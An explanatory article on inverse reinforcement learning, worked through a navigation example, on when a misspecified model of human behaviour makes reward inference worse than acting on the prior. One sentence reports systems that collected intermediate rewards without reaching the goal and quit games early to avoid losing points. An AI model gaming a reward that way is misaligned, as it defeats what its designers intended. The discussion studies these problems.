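# When to Trust a Prior over Rewards Instead of a Wrong Model of Human Behaviour

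## How a learner infers rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. The learner observes their behaviour and infers a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the learner searches for behaviour that scores well. Rudolf Kálmán posed an early version of the inverse problem in 1964, called inverse optimal control, and researchers have since used the idea in robotics, route planning and medicine.

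A system that infers rewards in this way, the learner, needs a human model, which is an assumption about how likely each behaviour is for each thing the person might want. Real people never behave quite as the model assumes. If the mismatch is bad enough, the learner does worse than if it had ignored the person and acted on its prior, the probabilities it gave to different rewards at the start. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that a wrong model of a biased person can make it better to "skip inference altogether and stick to the prior".

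### Why infer a reward at all

A driver can reach work by motorway in 20 minutes or by a quiet back road in 25. The designer of a navigation system could write a reward by hand that gives faster routes a higher score. But drivers also care about hills, scenery, safety and road surface, and they trade these off without ever stating how much each one matters, so the designer would have to guess.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared guessed rewards with rewards inferred from past trips. The study counted a recommended route as correct only if it exactly matched the route the driver took. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 39% of the time. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 43%, and an inferred reward reached just under 50%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the study could test only in a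 smaller region, the hand-tuned penalties did not help (44.8%, against 45.1% for the fastest route), while the inferred reward reached 55.6%.

These figures measure agreement with what drivers did, which can differ from what they want. According to the study, some of the inferred rewards will not reflect people's real preferences, even after heavy filtering of the data.

A system can also maximise a hand-written reward without doing what the designer wanted, because the designer wrote the wrong reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists systems that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

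### From prior to action

The unknown quantity is the reward parameter, θ. For the driver, θ is the value of a quiet road, measured in units of reward worth five minutes each. The back road is quiet but takes five minutes longer than the motorway, so its reward is higher by θ − 1. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that every driver either doesn't care about quiet (θ = 0) or would accept ten extra minutes of driving for it (θ = 2).

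The learner begins with a prior, which might give θ = 2 a probability of 0.3 and θ = 0 a probability of 0.7. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which set out this scheme, discusses how to choose a prior. A uniform prior suits a designer who has no idea what the rewards are. A prior concentrated around zero suits problems where most situations carry little reward or penalty, and one with peaks at both ends suits problems with a few valuable goals.

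Suppose the human model gives a driver with θ = 2 a 73% chance of taking the back road, and a driver with θ = 0 a 27% chance.

The learner now observes one trip, along the back road. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution over θ after the observation b:

$$P(\theta \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(b \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The numerator is 0.73 × 0.3 = 0.219 for θ = 2 and 0.27 × 0.7 = 0.189 for θ = 0. Dividing 0.219 by the sum of the two gives 0.54, so the probability that this driver values quiet rises from 0.3 to 0.54.

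Finally, the learner chooses a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for any distribution over rewards, the policy with the highest expected value is the one that is optimal for the *mean* reward. This is because a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the average of its values equals its value under the average reward. Before the trip, the mean of θ was 0.6 and the motorway was the best choice, with the back road 0.4 units worse. After the learner observes that one trip, the mean is 1.08 and the back road is narrowly better.

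The theorem applies to the prior as well as the posterior, so the two can be compared. It assumes that the learner maximises expected reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent method of the same Bayesian kind, also allows for risk-averse learners that look at the worst cases, and the mean is not enough for those learners.

For several trips, the learner multiplies the probabilities together, assuming that the driver's way of choosing stays fixed. After five back-road trips, it assigns a probability of 0.98 to θ = 2. It reaches the same probability even if the real cause was a closed slip road that the learner had no record of.

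Many practical systems estimate only the single θ that best fits the data instead of computing the distribution. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, attribute the popularity of this shortcut to how well it scales to large problems. But behaviour often fits many rewards equally well, and a single best guess does not show this. A best-fit learner also uses no prior, so anyone who wants to know whether it does better than the prior has to supply one.

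### The Boltzmann model

The 73% and 27% above come from the most common human model in the field. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r_\theta(c')}}$$

Here c is the chosen option, C is the set of options the person had, and r_θ(c) is the reward of c for someone with parameter θ. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When a choice's consequences unfold over time, the action's long-run value replaces the immediate reward.

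| β | Chance of back road if θ = 2 | Chance of back road if θ = 0 | Probability of θ = 2 after one back-road trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 |

At β = 0 the driver picks each route with equal probability, so the trip carries no information and the posterior equals the prior. At β = 10 a single trip nearly settles what she cares about. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out that as β grows without limit, the update becomes a hard constraint, and the learner rejects every θ under which a better option was available. If a driver who cares only about time misses the motorway exit once, this learner rejects her true θ.

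Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best possible reward, and assuming as little else about them as possible (formally, by taking the distribution with maximum entropy). A wider margin gives a lower β. This is a decent argument for using the formula as a default, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes are actually distributed this way.

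The same paper shows that the formula covers several kinds of behaviour. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have demonstrated, and pressing a robot's off switch is a choice between turning it off and letting it carry on. The formula also covers comparisons between two answers, the usual way of collecting preferences for training language models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that any reward-learning method includes some model of the human, even if its designers don't state it. Boltzmann choice remains a standard model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses it for robots learning from demonstrations, with a separate β for each feature of the task, since a person may demonstrate some features carefully and others carelessly.

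### Where the human model goes wrong

Hong and colleagues distinguish the policy the person actually follows, which generates the data, from the policy the learner assumes, which it uses to update its beliefs about rewards. The human model is misspecified when the two policies differ. In practice they always do, so the useful questions are where they differ and by how much.

A learner can infer the wrong rewards if its model leaves out biases in how the person chooses. A short-sighted driver might take the back road to avoid a two-minute queue at the motorway slip road, even though the motorway would still be quicker. An optimistic driver might take the back road because they assume the level crossing will be open. Neither cares about quiet, but a learner with a Boltzmann model counts both trips as evidence that they do. Chan and colleagues represent such biases as changes to the standard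 equation for planning ahead, where short-sightedness reduces the weight on later rewards and optimism inflates the probability of good outcomes.

Steinhardt and Evans give a numerical example in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After she has waited six days, a learner that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise is very confident that she hardly cares about the task. A learner that allows for the possibility that she over-weights the present never becomes confident of this. For most of the nine days, the first learner's estimate is less accurate than the one it started with. When Alice finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the learner now attributes her behaviour over the whole period to noise.

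False beliefs can mislead the learner in a similar way. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, and a learner that assumes the person has full knowledge infers that they like walking. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error assumed the person's policy was constant over time, which is false of anyone still learning the task. A wrong β is a less serious mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that assuming the wrong level of randomness amounts to multiplying the whole reward by a constant.

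A learner can be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A learner that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The mistake is in the set C in the Boltzmann formula, because the sum in the denominator includes an option she never considered. The learner makes the same mistake if it assumes the driver considered the motorway, when the driver hadn't heard that it had reopened.

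**Which features the reward can depend on.** *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who wants a robot arm to carry cups close to the table. The arm's list of things a person might care about does not include distance to the table, so no value of θ explains the person's pushes. The standard update still treats each push as evidence about which θ is right and does not test whether any value is right.

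A missing feature harms the prior as well. The prior and posterior are distributions over the same set of θ, so if the true reward is outside that set, neither gives it any probability. A learner that ignores the behaviour still cannot represent a reward for keeping the cup near the table. It only avoids the further error of interpreting the pushes as evidence for some other reward.

### What falling back to the prior means

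A learner that falls back to the prior ignores the observed behaviour and chooses the action that is best on average under the prior. This is the optimal action for the prior's mean reward, by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. For the driver, the mean of θ is 0.6, so the learner takes the motorway no matter how many back-road trips it has observed.

How well falling back on the prior works depends on the prior. If the prior is uniform between −r and r in every situation, its mean is zero everywhere, so all actions tie and it gives no guidance. A prior that contains knowledge, such as that most commuters want to get to work quickly, is much harder to improve on.

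When the car falls back on its prior, it still drives somewhere, and a prior that leans strongly one way can lead to drastic action. Freedman and colleagues would instead have the robot revert to "some safe baseline policy" when a person does something that the human model rules out completely. A designer picks such a policy because little can go wrong under it, whereas the best action under the prior is the one with the highest average reward, which may be quite risky.

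*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a blindly obedient robot that carries out the latest order and needs no estimate of θ. If a person tells it to take the back road, it does, whereas a learner that has fallen back to the prior would not.

Copying the person also relies entirely on behaviour, without inferring a reward. A system that does this repeats the person's mistakes and fails when the situation changes. Hong and colleagues give this failure as the reason to infer a reward, because nobody knows in advance where the system will have to act, and a reward can be optimised again under new conditions. Chan and colleagues add the case of a robot whose body moves differently from the demonstrator's. If the driver moves to a new town, a copying system has no trips to copy, but a learner that has fallen back to the prior can still use the map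 to compute the best route for someone whose θ is 0.6.

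## What it means for the prior to do better

Researchers score a learner either on its beliefs about θ or on the action it takes based on those beliefs. The same learner watching the same person can do worse than the prior on one score and better on the other. The comparison is simplest when the prior is accurate, meaning that if it gives θ = 2 a probability of 0.3, then 30% of drivers value quiet.

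### Scoring beliefs

The usual score for beliefs is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true θ. A learner that gives the truth a probability of 0.9 loses 0.11 nats, one that gives it 0.5 loses 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 loses 4.6. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) note in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* that log loss is a proper score, meaning that the true distribution has a lower expected loss than any other. A learner therefore can't improve its average score by reporting more or less confidence than the evidence warrants.

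P denotes the true probabilities and Q the learner's. The learner has the right prior but the wrong model of human behaviour, so after seeing behaviour b, its posterior Q(θ | b) differs from the correct posterior P(θ | b).

A learner that falls back to the prior has an expected log loss of H(θ), the entropy of the prior. A learner that updates with the correct human model has an expected log loss of H(θ | b), the entropy that remains on average once it has seen the behaviour. The difference between them is the mutual information between behaviour and reward:

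$$I(\theta; b) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid b)$$

Mutual information is zero when people with different rewards behave alike. It reaches its maximum, H(θ), when the behaviour determines θ. As Chan and colleagues point out, mutual information also caps how far any inference method can improve on the prior's log loss.

A learner with the wrong human model pays an extra cost on top of H(θ | b):

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln Q(\theta \mid b)\right] = H(\theta \mid b) + \mathbb{E}_b\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid b)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid b)\big)\right]$$

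The extra cost is the KL divergence from the correct posterior to the learner's posterior, averaged over the behaviours the learner might see. Subtracting the whole expression from H(θ) gives the learner's improvement over the prior:

$$\text{improvement} = I(\theta; b) - \mathbb{E}_b\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid b)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid b)\big)\right]$$

So inference beats the prior on log loss exactly when the average KL divergence is smaller than the mutual information. This means the learner must lose less by misreading the behaviour than it would have gained by reading it correctly.

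The less the behaviour reveals about the reward, the less the learner can misread it before doing worse than the prior. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a car merges into traffic and its driver has one of four possible rewards. The behaviour carries 0.696 nats of information about the reward when the driver plans three steps ahead, but only 0.004 nats when the driver plans seven steps ahead, because all four rewards then lead to much the same manoeuvre. A learner watching the seven-step driver therefore has almost nothing to gain, and it does worse than the prior if its average misreading exceeds 0.004 nats.

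Neuroscientists compute the same average KL divergence for decoders that estimate what an animal saw from the firing of its neurons. These decoders often treat neurons as independent when their firing is correlated. *Disambiguating the Role of Noise Correlations When Decoding Neural Populations Together* (Eyherabide, 2016) reports that the resulting measure of loss can exceed all the information the neurons transmit, which is partly why researchers have read it as an upper bound on the true loss. A loss this large is an ordinary result under log loss, which penalises a confident wrong belief more than having no evidence at all.

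### Scoring actions

Suppose half of all drivers value quiet (θ = 2) and half care only about time (θ = 0). With the rewards from the earlier example, each driver gets one more unit of reward on the route that suits them. The learner sees one trip. Drivers take the route that suits them 60% of the time, but the learner assumes they do so 90% of the time. In Boltzmann terms, the true β is about 0.4, but the learner assumes it is about 2.2.

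After the trip, the learner gives a probability of 0.9 to the reward that the trip points to. Its expected log loss is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.9 - 0.4 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.98$$

The prior's log loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so the learner would have had better beliefs if it had ignored the trip. With the correct model, its loss would have been 0.67. The trip therefore carries only 0.02 nats of information, and misreading it adds 0.31 nats to the learner's loss. To beat the prior here, the learner would have to assume a reliability between 50% and about 69%.

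Seeing the trip improves the same learner's route recommendations, even though it makes the learner's beliefs worse. The learner sends each driver down the road it saw her take, which is right 60% of the time. With only the prior, it would have to guess, and would be right 50% of the time. Average regret, measured against a learner that knows θ, is 0.4 units with the trip and 0.5 without it.

This happens because the best route depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half. The correct value of 0.6 and the learner's 0.9 are both above it, so the exaggeration does no harm here. It could do harm in a decision that required more confidence. Suppose an action gains 1 − c if the trip points to the driver's true reward and loses c if it doesn't. The action is worth taking only when the probability of a gain is above c, and its true average value is 0.6 − c. A learner using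 the prior takes it when c is below 0.5, while the overconfident learner takes it when c is below 0.9. When c is between 0.5 and 0.6, the overconfident learner does better. When c is between 0.6 and 0.9, it takes an action that loses on average.

Log loss adds up the results over every such threshold, weighting each by 1/(c(1 − c)). The range from 0.5 to 0.6 contributes the gain of 0.02 nats, the mutual information, and the range from 0.6 to 0.9 contributes the loss of 0.31 nats, the KL divergence. This suggests using log loss when the designer doesn't yet know what decisions the learner's beliefs will inform. If the designer knows the decision, the reward from it is the better test, and it can penalise inaccurate beliefs much less.

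Other scores for beliefs behave differently. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) measures performance by posterior probabilities instead of mutual information when the human model is wrong. In its simulated grid, a learner that was wrong about how the person was learning often did only slightly better than the prior of 4%. A plain average of posterior probabilities, however, rewards overconfidence. In the driver example, the learner that assumes 90% gives the truth an average probability of 0.58, while the learner with the correct model gives it only 0.52.

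### A single trip against a confident prior

The even prior made the learner's task easy because any trip was better than a guess. Suppose instead that 80% of drivers care only about time, and the learner knows this. It sees a driver take the back road and assumes that trips are 90% reliable. The weight on "values quiet" is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the weight on "cares only about time" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability that she values quiet is therefore 0.69, so the learner recommends the back road.

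If the learner had used the true reliability of 60%, the weights would have been 0.12 and 0.32, the probability would have been 0.27, and the learner would have stayed with the motorway. Instead, it follows whatever trip it sees and is right 60% of the time, while the prior alone is right 80% of the time. In this case the prior also has the lower log loss, at 0.50 compared with 0.72 for the learner.

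Let r be the driver's true reliability and q the reliability the learner assumes, with q at least one half. A back-road trip changes the recommendation only if

$$0.2\,q > 0.8\,(1 - q), \quad \text{that is, if } q > 0.8$$

If q is below 0.8, the learner recommends the motorway whatever trip it observes, and is right 80% of the time. If q is above 0.8, it recommends the route taken on that trip and is right with probability r.

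| | Learner assumes below 0.8 | Learner assumes above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's reliability below 0.8 | Same as the prior (80% right) | Worse than the prior |
| Driver's reliability above 0.8 | Same as the prior, and misses a possible gain | Better than the prior |

Harm can therefore occur only when the true reliability is below 0.8 and the assumed reliability is above it. For a prior that gives its favourite a probability p, the threshold is p instead of 0.8.

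The size of the error in the human model does not determine whether the prior does better. If a learner assumes that a driver manages 79% when the driver actually manages 60%, the error is large but harmless, because the learner never acts on it. A learner that assumes 81% for a driver who manages 79% does slightly worse than the prior, even though its error is much smaller.

Psychologists have long faced this comparison in diagnosis. If 80% of a clinic's patients do not have a condition, a test that is right 60% of the time makes more mistakes than assuming nobody has it. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, judged tests by whether they led to more correct decisions than using the base rates alone would.

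The harmful learner in the table overreacts, meaning that its posterior moves further from the prior than the correct posterior does. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example. An action pays 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one, and doing nothing pays 0, so the action is worth taking only if the probability of the good state is above 60%. That probability starts at 50%, and a signal either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 9/16, about 56%. A learner that updates correctly never acts and earns 0. A learner that overreacts to the encouraging signal and moves to 5/8, or 62.5%, takes the action and loses 1.9 on average each time. The encouraging signal arrives eight times in nine, so the average loss over all signals is about 1.7.

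Whitmeyer notes that for any overreacting learner, there are decisions in which this loss, compared with having no information, is arbitrarily large. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a setting in which someone else picks the decision to exploit the learner.

Underreaction is much safer. Suppose the learner's posterior is a blend of the prior and the correct posterior. If the learner switches away from the action that is best under the prior, the new action must be at least as good under the blend. It is no better under the prior, so it must be at least as good under the correct posterior. An underreacting learner may therefore miss opportunities, but on average it does no worse than if it had kept the prior. Its average log loss is also no worse, because the logarithm is concave. This gives a designer who is unsure of a driver's reliability a reason to choose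 a low estimate.

### How many trips it takes

Repeated trips can rescue the overconfident learner. Suppose the prior is still 0.8, the driver is still right 60% of the time, and her mistakes on different trips are independent. A learner that assumes 90% reliability follows the majority of the trips, even when the majority is a single trip, because one extra trip multiplies the odds by nine and the prior's odds are only four to one. After n trips, with n odd, it is right with the probability that more than half of them point the right way. For 17 trips this is

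$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{17-k} \approx 0.801$$

For 15 trips the sum is 0.787, so 17 is the first odd number at which following the majority beats the prior's 80%.

| Trips observed | Right route, if 60% of trips suit the driver | Right route, if 45% of trips suit the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 15 | 79% | 35% |
| 17 | 80.1% | 34% |
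| 101 | 98% | 16% |

An even number of trips can split equally between the two roads. The trips then cancel out and the learner is left with the prior, which is right 80% of the time. Because of these ties, the learner is right 80.6% of the time after 12 trips. A thirteenth trip breaks every tie with a single unreliable observation, which lowers the figure to 77%. A learner that assumed the true 60% would favour the back road only after seeing at least four more trips on it than on the motorway. After 17 trips, it would be right 86% of the time.

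The overconfident learner's beliefs take longer to improve on the prior than its actions do. With the even prior, it chooses better routes than the prior from the first trip, and after 17 trips it picks the right route 80% of the time, against 50% for the prior. But its log loss has risen from 0.98 to 1.08, because when the majority misleads it, the learner is now almost certain of the wrong answer. Its log loss doesn't fall below the prior's 0.69 until about 40 trips.

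This kind of overconfidence does little harm in the very long run. *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) ranks biased learners by how well they do in every possible decision once they have seen enough signals. The ranking depends on how quickly their beliefs settle on the truth. A learner that multiplies the log-odds from every signal by the same factor settles as quickly as one with the correct model, and the overconfident learner here does this with a factor of about 5.4 for each trip. A learner that exaggerates evidence more in one direction than the other does worse in the long run, even if the imbalance is tiny. After a single signal the order can reverse, because the smaller distortion then does less harm.

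All of this depends on the driver being right more than half the time. Each trip moves the learner's log-odds on the true reward by an average of

$$(2r - 1)\,\ln\frac{q}{1 - q}$$

If r is below one half, this is negative for any q above one half. With r = 0.45 and q = 0.9, the learner moves an average of 0.22 nats towards the wrong answer with each trip, and its log loss eventually grows by about that much per trip, without limit. After 1,001 trips, it recommends the right route less than 0.1% of the time. A q closer to one half slows the drift, but the learner still converges on the wrong answer. The short-sighted driver who dodges the slip-road queue on most mornings would mislead a learner in this way for as long as it watched her.

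Independence between trips matters too. If one closed slip road determined the route on all 17 trips, following the majority would be no more reliable than following a single trip.

### When the prior is wrong

A designer's guess about what drivers want may be as poor as the guess about how they choose. Suppose the learner's prior still assigns a probability of 0.8 to "cares only about time", but only 30% of drivers care only about time. A learner that relies on this prior will recommend the wrong route to most people.

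| Learner, after one trip | Right route | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the prior | 30% | 1.19 |
| Updates, and correctly assumes 60% reliability | 30% | 1.16 |
| Updates, and wrongly assumes 90% reliability | 60% | 1.31 |

The learner with the correct human model improves its beliefs slightly but never recommends the back road, because a single trip at 60% reliability can't outweigh such a confident prior. The learner with the wrong human model recommends the right route twice as often, because its two errors happen to push its recommendations in opposite directions. The earlier rule therefore splits into two parts. Whether the learner follows the trip depends on the prior it *believes* (0.8), and whether following the trip is a mistake depends on the *true* share of drivers suited to the route the prior favours (0.3).

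For log loss, there is an exact expression that covers a wrong prior and a wrong human model together. It comes from splitting the KL divergence between the true and assumed joint distributions of θ and b in two different ways and equating the results:

$$\text{improvement} = I(\theta; b) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(b \mid \theta)\,\|\,Q(b \mid \theta)\big)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(b)\,\|\,Q(b)\big)$$

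The middle term measures how badly the human model predicts the behaviour of people whose θ is known. The last term measures how badly the learner predicts the overall mix of behaviour, and it can't be negative. So if the middle term is smaller than the mutual information, inference beats the learner's prior on log loss, however bad that prior is, provided it gives the true θ some probability. With a correct human model, the middle term is zero and the improvement is at least the mutual information. A bad prior makes the behaviour more useful, but a badly misread trip may still not help, as the 1.31 in the table shows.

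*Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) finds similarly mixed results for people with noisy priors who apply one fixed updating rule to every problem. The rule improves many of their decisions, but for a significant range of problems they would do better to ignore the signals. Frick and colleagues give a condition under which ignoring the signal is never better, for a learner that decides after one signal. One learner does at least as well as another in every decision if, after each possible signal, its posterior is a blend of the correct posterior and the other learner's belief. If the other learner never moves from its wrong prior, the condition describes a learner that moves from that prior towards the correct posterior without passing it.

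With more data, a wrong prior usually matters less. Jeon and Van Roy bound a learner's average error in predicting the next observation when its prior is wrong but its model of how the data arise is right. The prior's contribution to the bound is the KL divergence from the true distribution of θ to the learner's prior, divided by the number of observations, so it shrinks towards zero. Their example is a linear regression where the prior has the wrong mean. In a second example, the prior fixes the weight of one relevant feature at zero, and the bound then includes a term that does not shrink with more data.

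## Why free information should never hurt, and which premise fails

Suppose 80% of drivers care only about time. A learner that assumes trips are 90% reliable, when they are only 60% reliable, does worse after seeing a trip than before. This seems to contradict I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, as Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge*.

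### The theorem and its premises

The proof is easiest to follow with that learner's own numbers. Its prior and its human model together give a probability to each combination of reward and trip:

| Learner's model | Motorway trip | Back-road trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about time | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Values quiet | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

If the learner decides without looking, it has to pick one row and accept that row's total. Its best choice is to recommend the motorway to everyone, which it expects to be right 80% of the time. If it looks first, it can pick the larger number in each column, 0.72 in the first and 0.18 in the second, so it expects to be right 90% of the time. Looking first can't lower the total it expects, because it can still pick the same row in both columns.

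In general, for actions a and behaviours b,

$$\sum_b P(b)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\theta) \mid b\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_b P(b)\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\theta) \mid b\right]$$

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of deciding now. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe this as comparing an average of maximums with a maximum average. The two are equal only if one action is best whatever the learner observes. The guarantee holds on average, so an individual trip can still mislead the learner.

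The proof relies on five premises:

1. The evidence is free. Looking costs nothing and does not change what any outcome is worth. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the case of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after finding out who the villain is.
2. The state of the world does not depend on the choice to look. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure of it by lighting the match.
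3. One probability distribution covers the evidence and the states together.
4. The decision maker is certain that it will update by conditioning on what it sees and then take the action with the highest expected utility.
5. The distribution that guides the decision is also the one that scores it.

Philosophers have concentrated on the premise that the state is independent of whether you look. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Suppose she offers you a peek inside, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news would be that you had done them. Someone who follows it refuses the peek, because they would take both boxes after looking, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. A learner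 that reads a log of past trips doesn't have this problem, because reading the log does not affect what the driver wants.

### The premise that a wrong human model breaks

The overconfident learner satisfies the first four premises. Its probabilities are coherent, and it conditions on the trip correctly. The fifth premise fails, because drivers' actual behaviour has a different distribution:

| True probabilities | Motorway trip | Back-road trip | Total |
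|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about time | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Values quiet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The learner still picks the top row after a motorway trip and the bottom row after a back-road trip, so it is right 0.48 + 0.12 = 60% of the time. A learner that knew these probabilities would pick the top row both times and be right 80% of the time. Good's theorem holds within each table, but it does not cover a learner that chooses using one table when the other gives the true probabilities.

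So the learner can't find the problem by calculating the value of information, because it uses its own model for the calculation and the result is never negative, however bad the model is. Either someone else has to notice the loss, or the learner needs a wider model that treats the driver's reliability as uncertain.

Skyrms shows that the theorem holds without conditioning, provided the decision maker trusts her future beliefs. That is, supposing she will later give something a probability of q, she gives it a probability of q now. An outsider can apply the same test to the learner. If drivers value quiet in 69% of the cases where the learner assigns that a probability of 69%, and likewise for every other probability it assigns, then the trips can't hurt it on average. The overconfident learner fails this test because it assigns 69% after every back-road trip, when the true figure is 27%.

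A wrong prior causes a different problem. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) studies two people who agree on what the evidence means but have different priors. Under certain conditions on how the evidence is ordered, each expects better evidence to bring the other's average estimate closer to their own prior average. A designer who distrusts only the learner's prior can therefore expect more trips to help correct it. A designer who distrusts the human model cannot count on this. If she agrees that 20% of drivers value quiet, and knows that trips are 60% reliable, she expects one trip to move the learner's average probability from their shared prior of 0.20 to 0.32.

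### Deciding for someone who may misread the evidence

A decision maker can also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that rational people should have this doubt, since nobody can be certain they will never commit the gambler's fallacy or overreact to a test result.

In one of his examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know, and can see the first toss before she bets. If she sees heads and conditions correctly, she gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss and takes an even bet of $1, which is worth $0.33 on average. But she thinks she might overreact and become 90% confident. She would then take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which loses $2 on average by her present probabilities. If Ann thinks the chance of overreacting is above one in seven, she should refuse to see the first toss.

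Neth proves that if there is any chance a person will fail to condition, some free information is harmful in some decision. The proof assumes that payoffs can take any value within a range, and that how the person will misread the evidence is unrelated to which action is best. But in the example, Ann has no reason to refuse the first toss when her doubts are small. At a 5% chance of overreacting, it is still worth about $0.22 to her.

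As Neth notes, Good recognised in 1974 that the theorem does not apply when one person decides whether another should get information. A designer who decides whether a learner should use people's behaviour is in that position. Suppose the designer thinks there is a probability ε that drivers are 60% reliable, and otherwise accepts the learner's figure of 90%. If she lets the learner use one trip, she expects the learner to be right with probability 0.9 − 0.3ε. If the learner's prior is right 80% of the time, she should withhold the trip when ε is above one third. The learner's own calculation would always favour using the trip, because it assumes drivers are 90% reliable.

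Neth also points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 model of AI systems that defer to humans depends on information never having negative value.

### When more informative observations give worse results

Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none. In the early 1950s David Blackwell proved a more general result that compares two sources of evidence. One source is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. A decision maker with the correct model does at least as well with the more informative source in every decision.

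Thirteen trips are more informative than twelve in this sense, because anyone with thirteen can delete one. Yet the overconfident learner recommends the right route 80.6% of the time after twelve trips and 77% of the time after thirteen.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) gives the exact condition under which this can happen. It considers an experimenter who collects data for someone else to act on, using a rule that the experimenter can't change. The experimenter's expected loss is the loss under the best possible use of the data, plus a penalty for the rule's departure from that use. Under log loss, the penalty for a learner with the wrong human model is the average KL divergence. For rules that depend only on the correct posterior, the paper proves that more informative data never hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function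 of that posterior. Concavity means that spreading beliefs around an average can't raise the average loss.

In the driver example, let x be the correct probability that the driver values quiet. A learner that knows x recommends the back road when x is above 0.5, so its chance of error is a concave function of x that rises to one half and then falls. The overconfident learner treats every trip as stronger evidence than it is, so it switches to the back road once x passes about 0.24, where its chance of error jumps from 0.24 to 0.76. Before any trip, x is 0.20 and the chance of error is 0.20. A trip moves x to 0.14 with probability 0.56 or to 0.27 with probability 0.44. The second value is above the switching point, so the chance of error there is 0.73. The average chance of error after a trip is therefore 0.56 × 0.14 + 0.44 × 0.73, or 0.40, compared with 0.20 before it.

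Underreacting does not restore Blackwell's ordering. An underreacting learner does no worse on average than if it acted on its prior, but Whitmeyer notes that it can fail to take advantage of additional information, so it may do worse with a more informative source than with a less informative one.

The failure matters most when a learner chooses what to observe, because picking the observation with the highest expected gain favours the places where the model is most overconfident. Suppose a learner has a prior that is right 80% of the time and can watch a driver at one of two junctions. It assumes that the driver's choices are 90% reliable at the first junction and 85% reliable at the second. The second figure is correct, but the true figure for the first is 60%. The learner picks the first junction, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. At the second junction, its accuracy would have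 risen to 85%.

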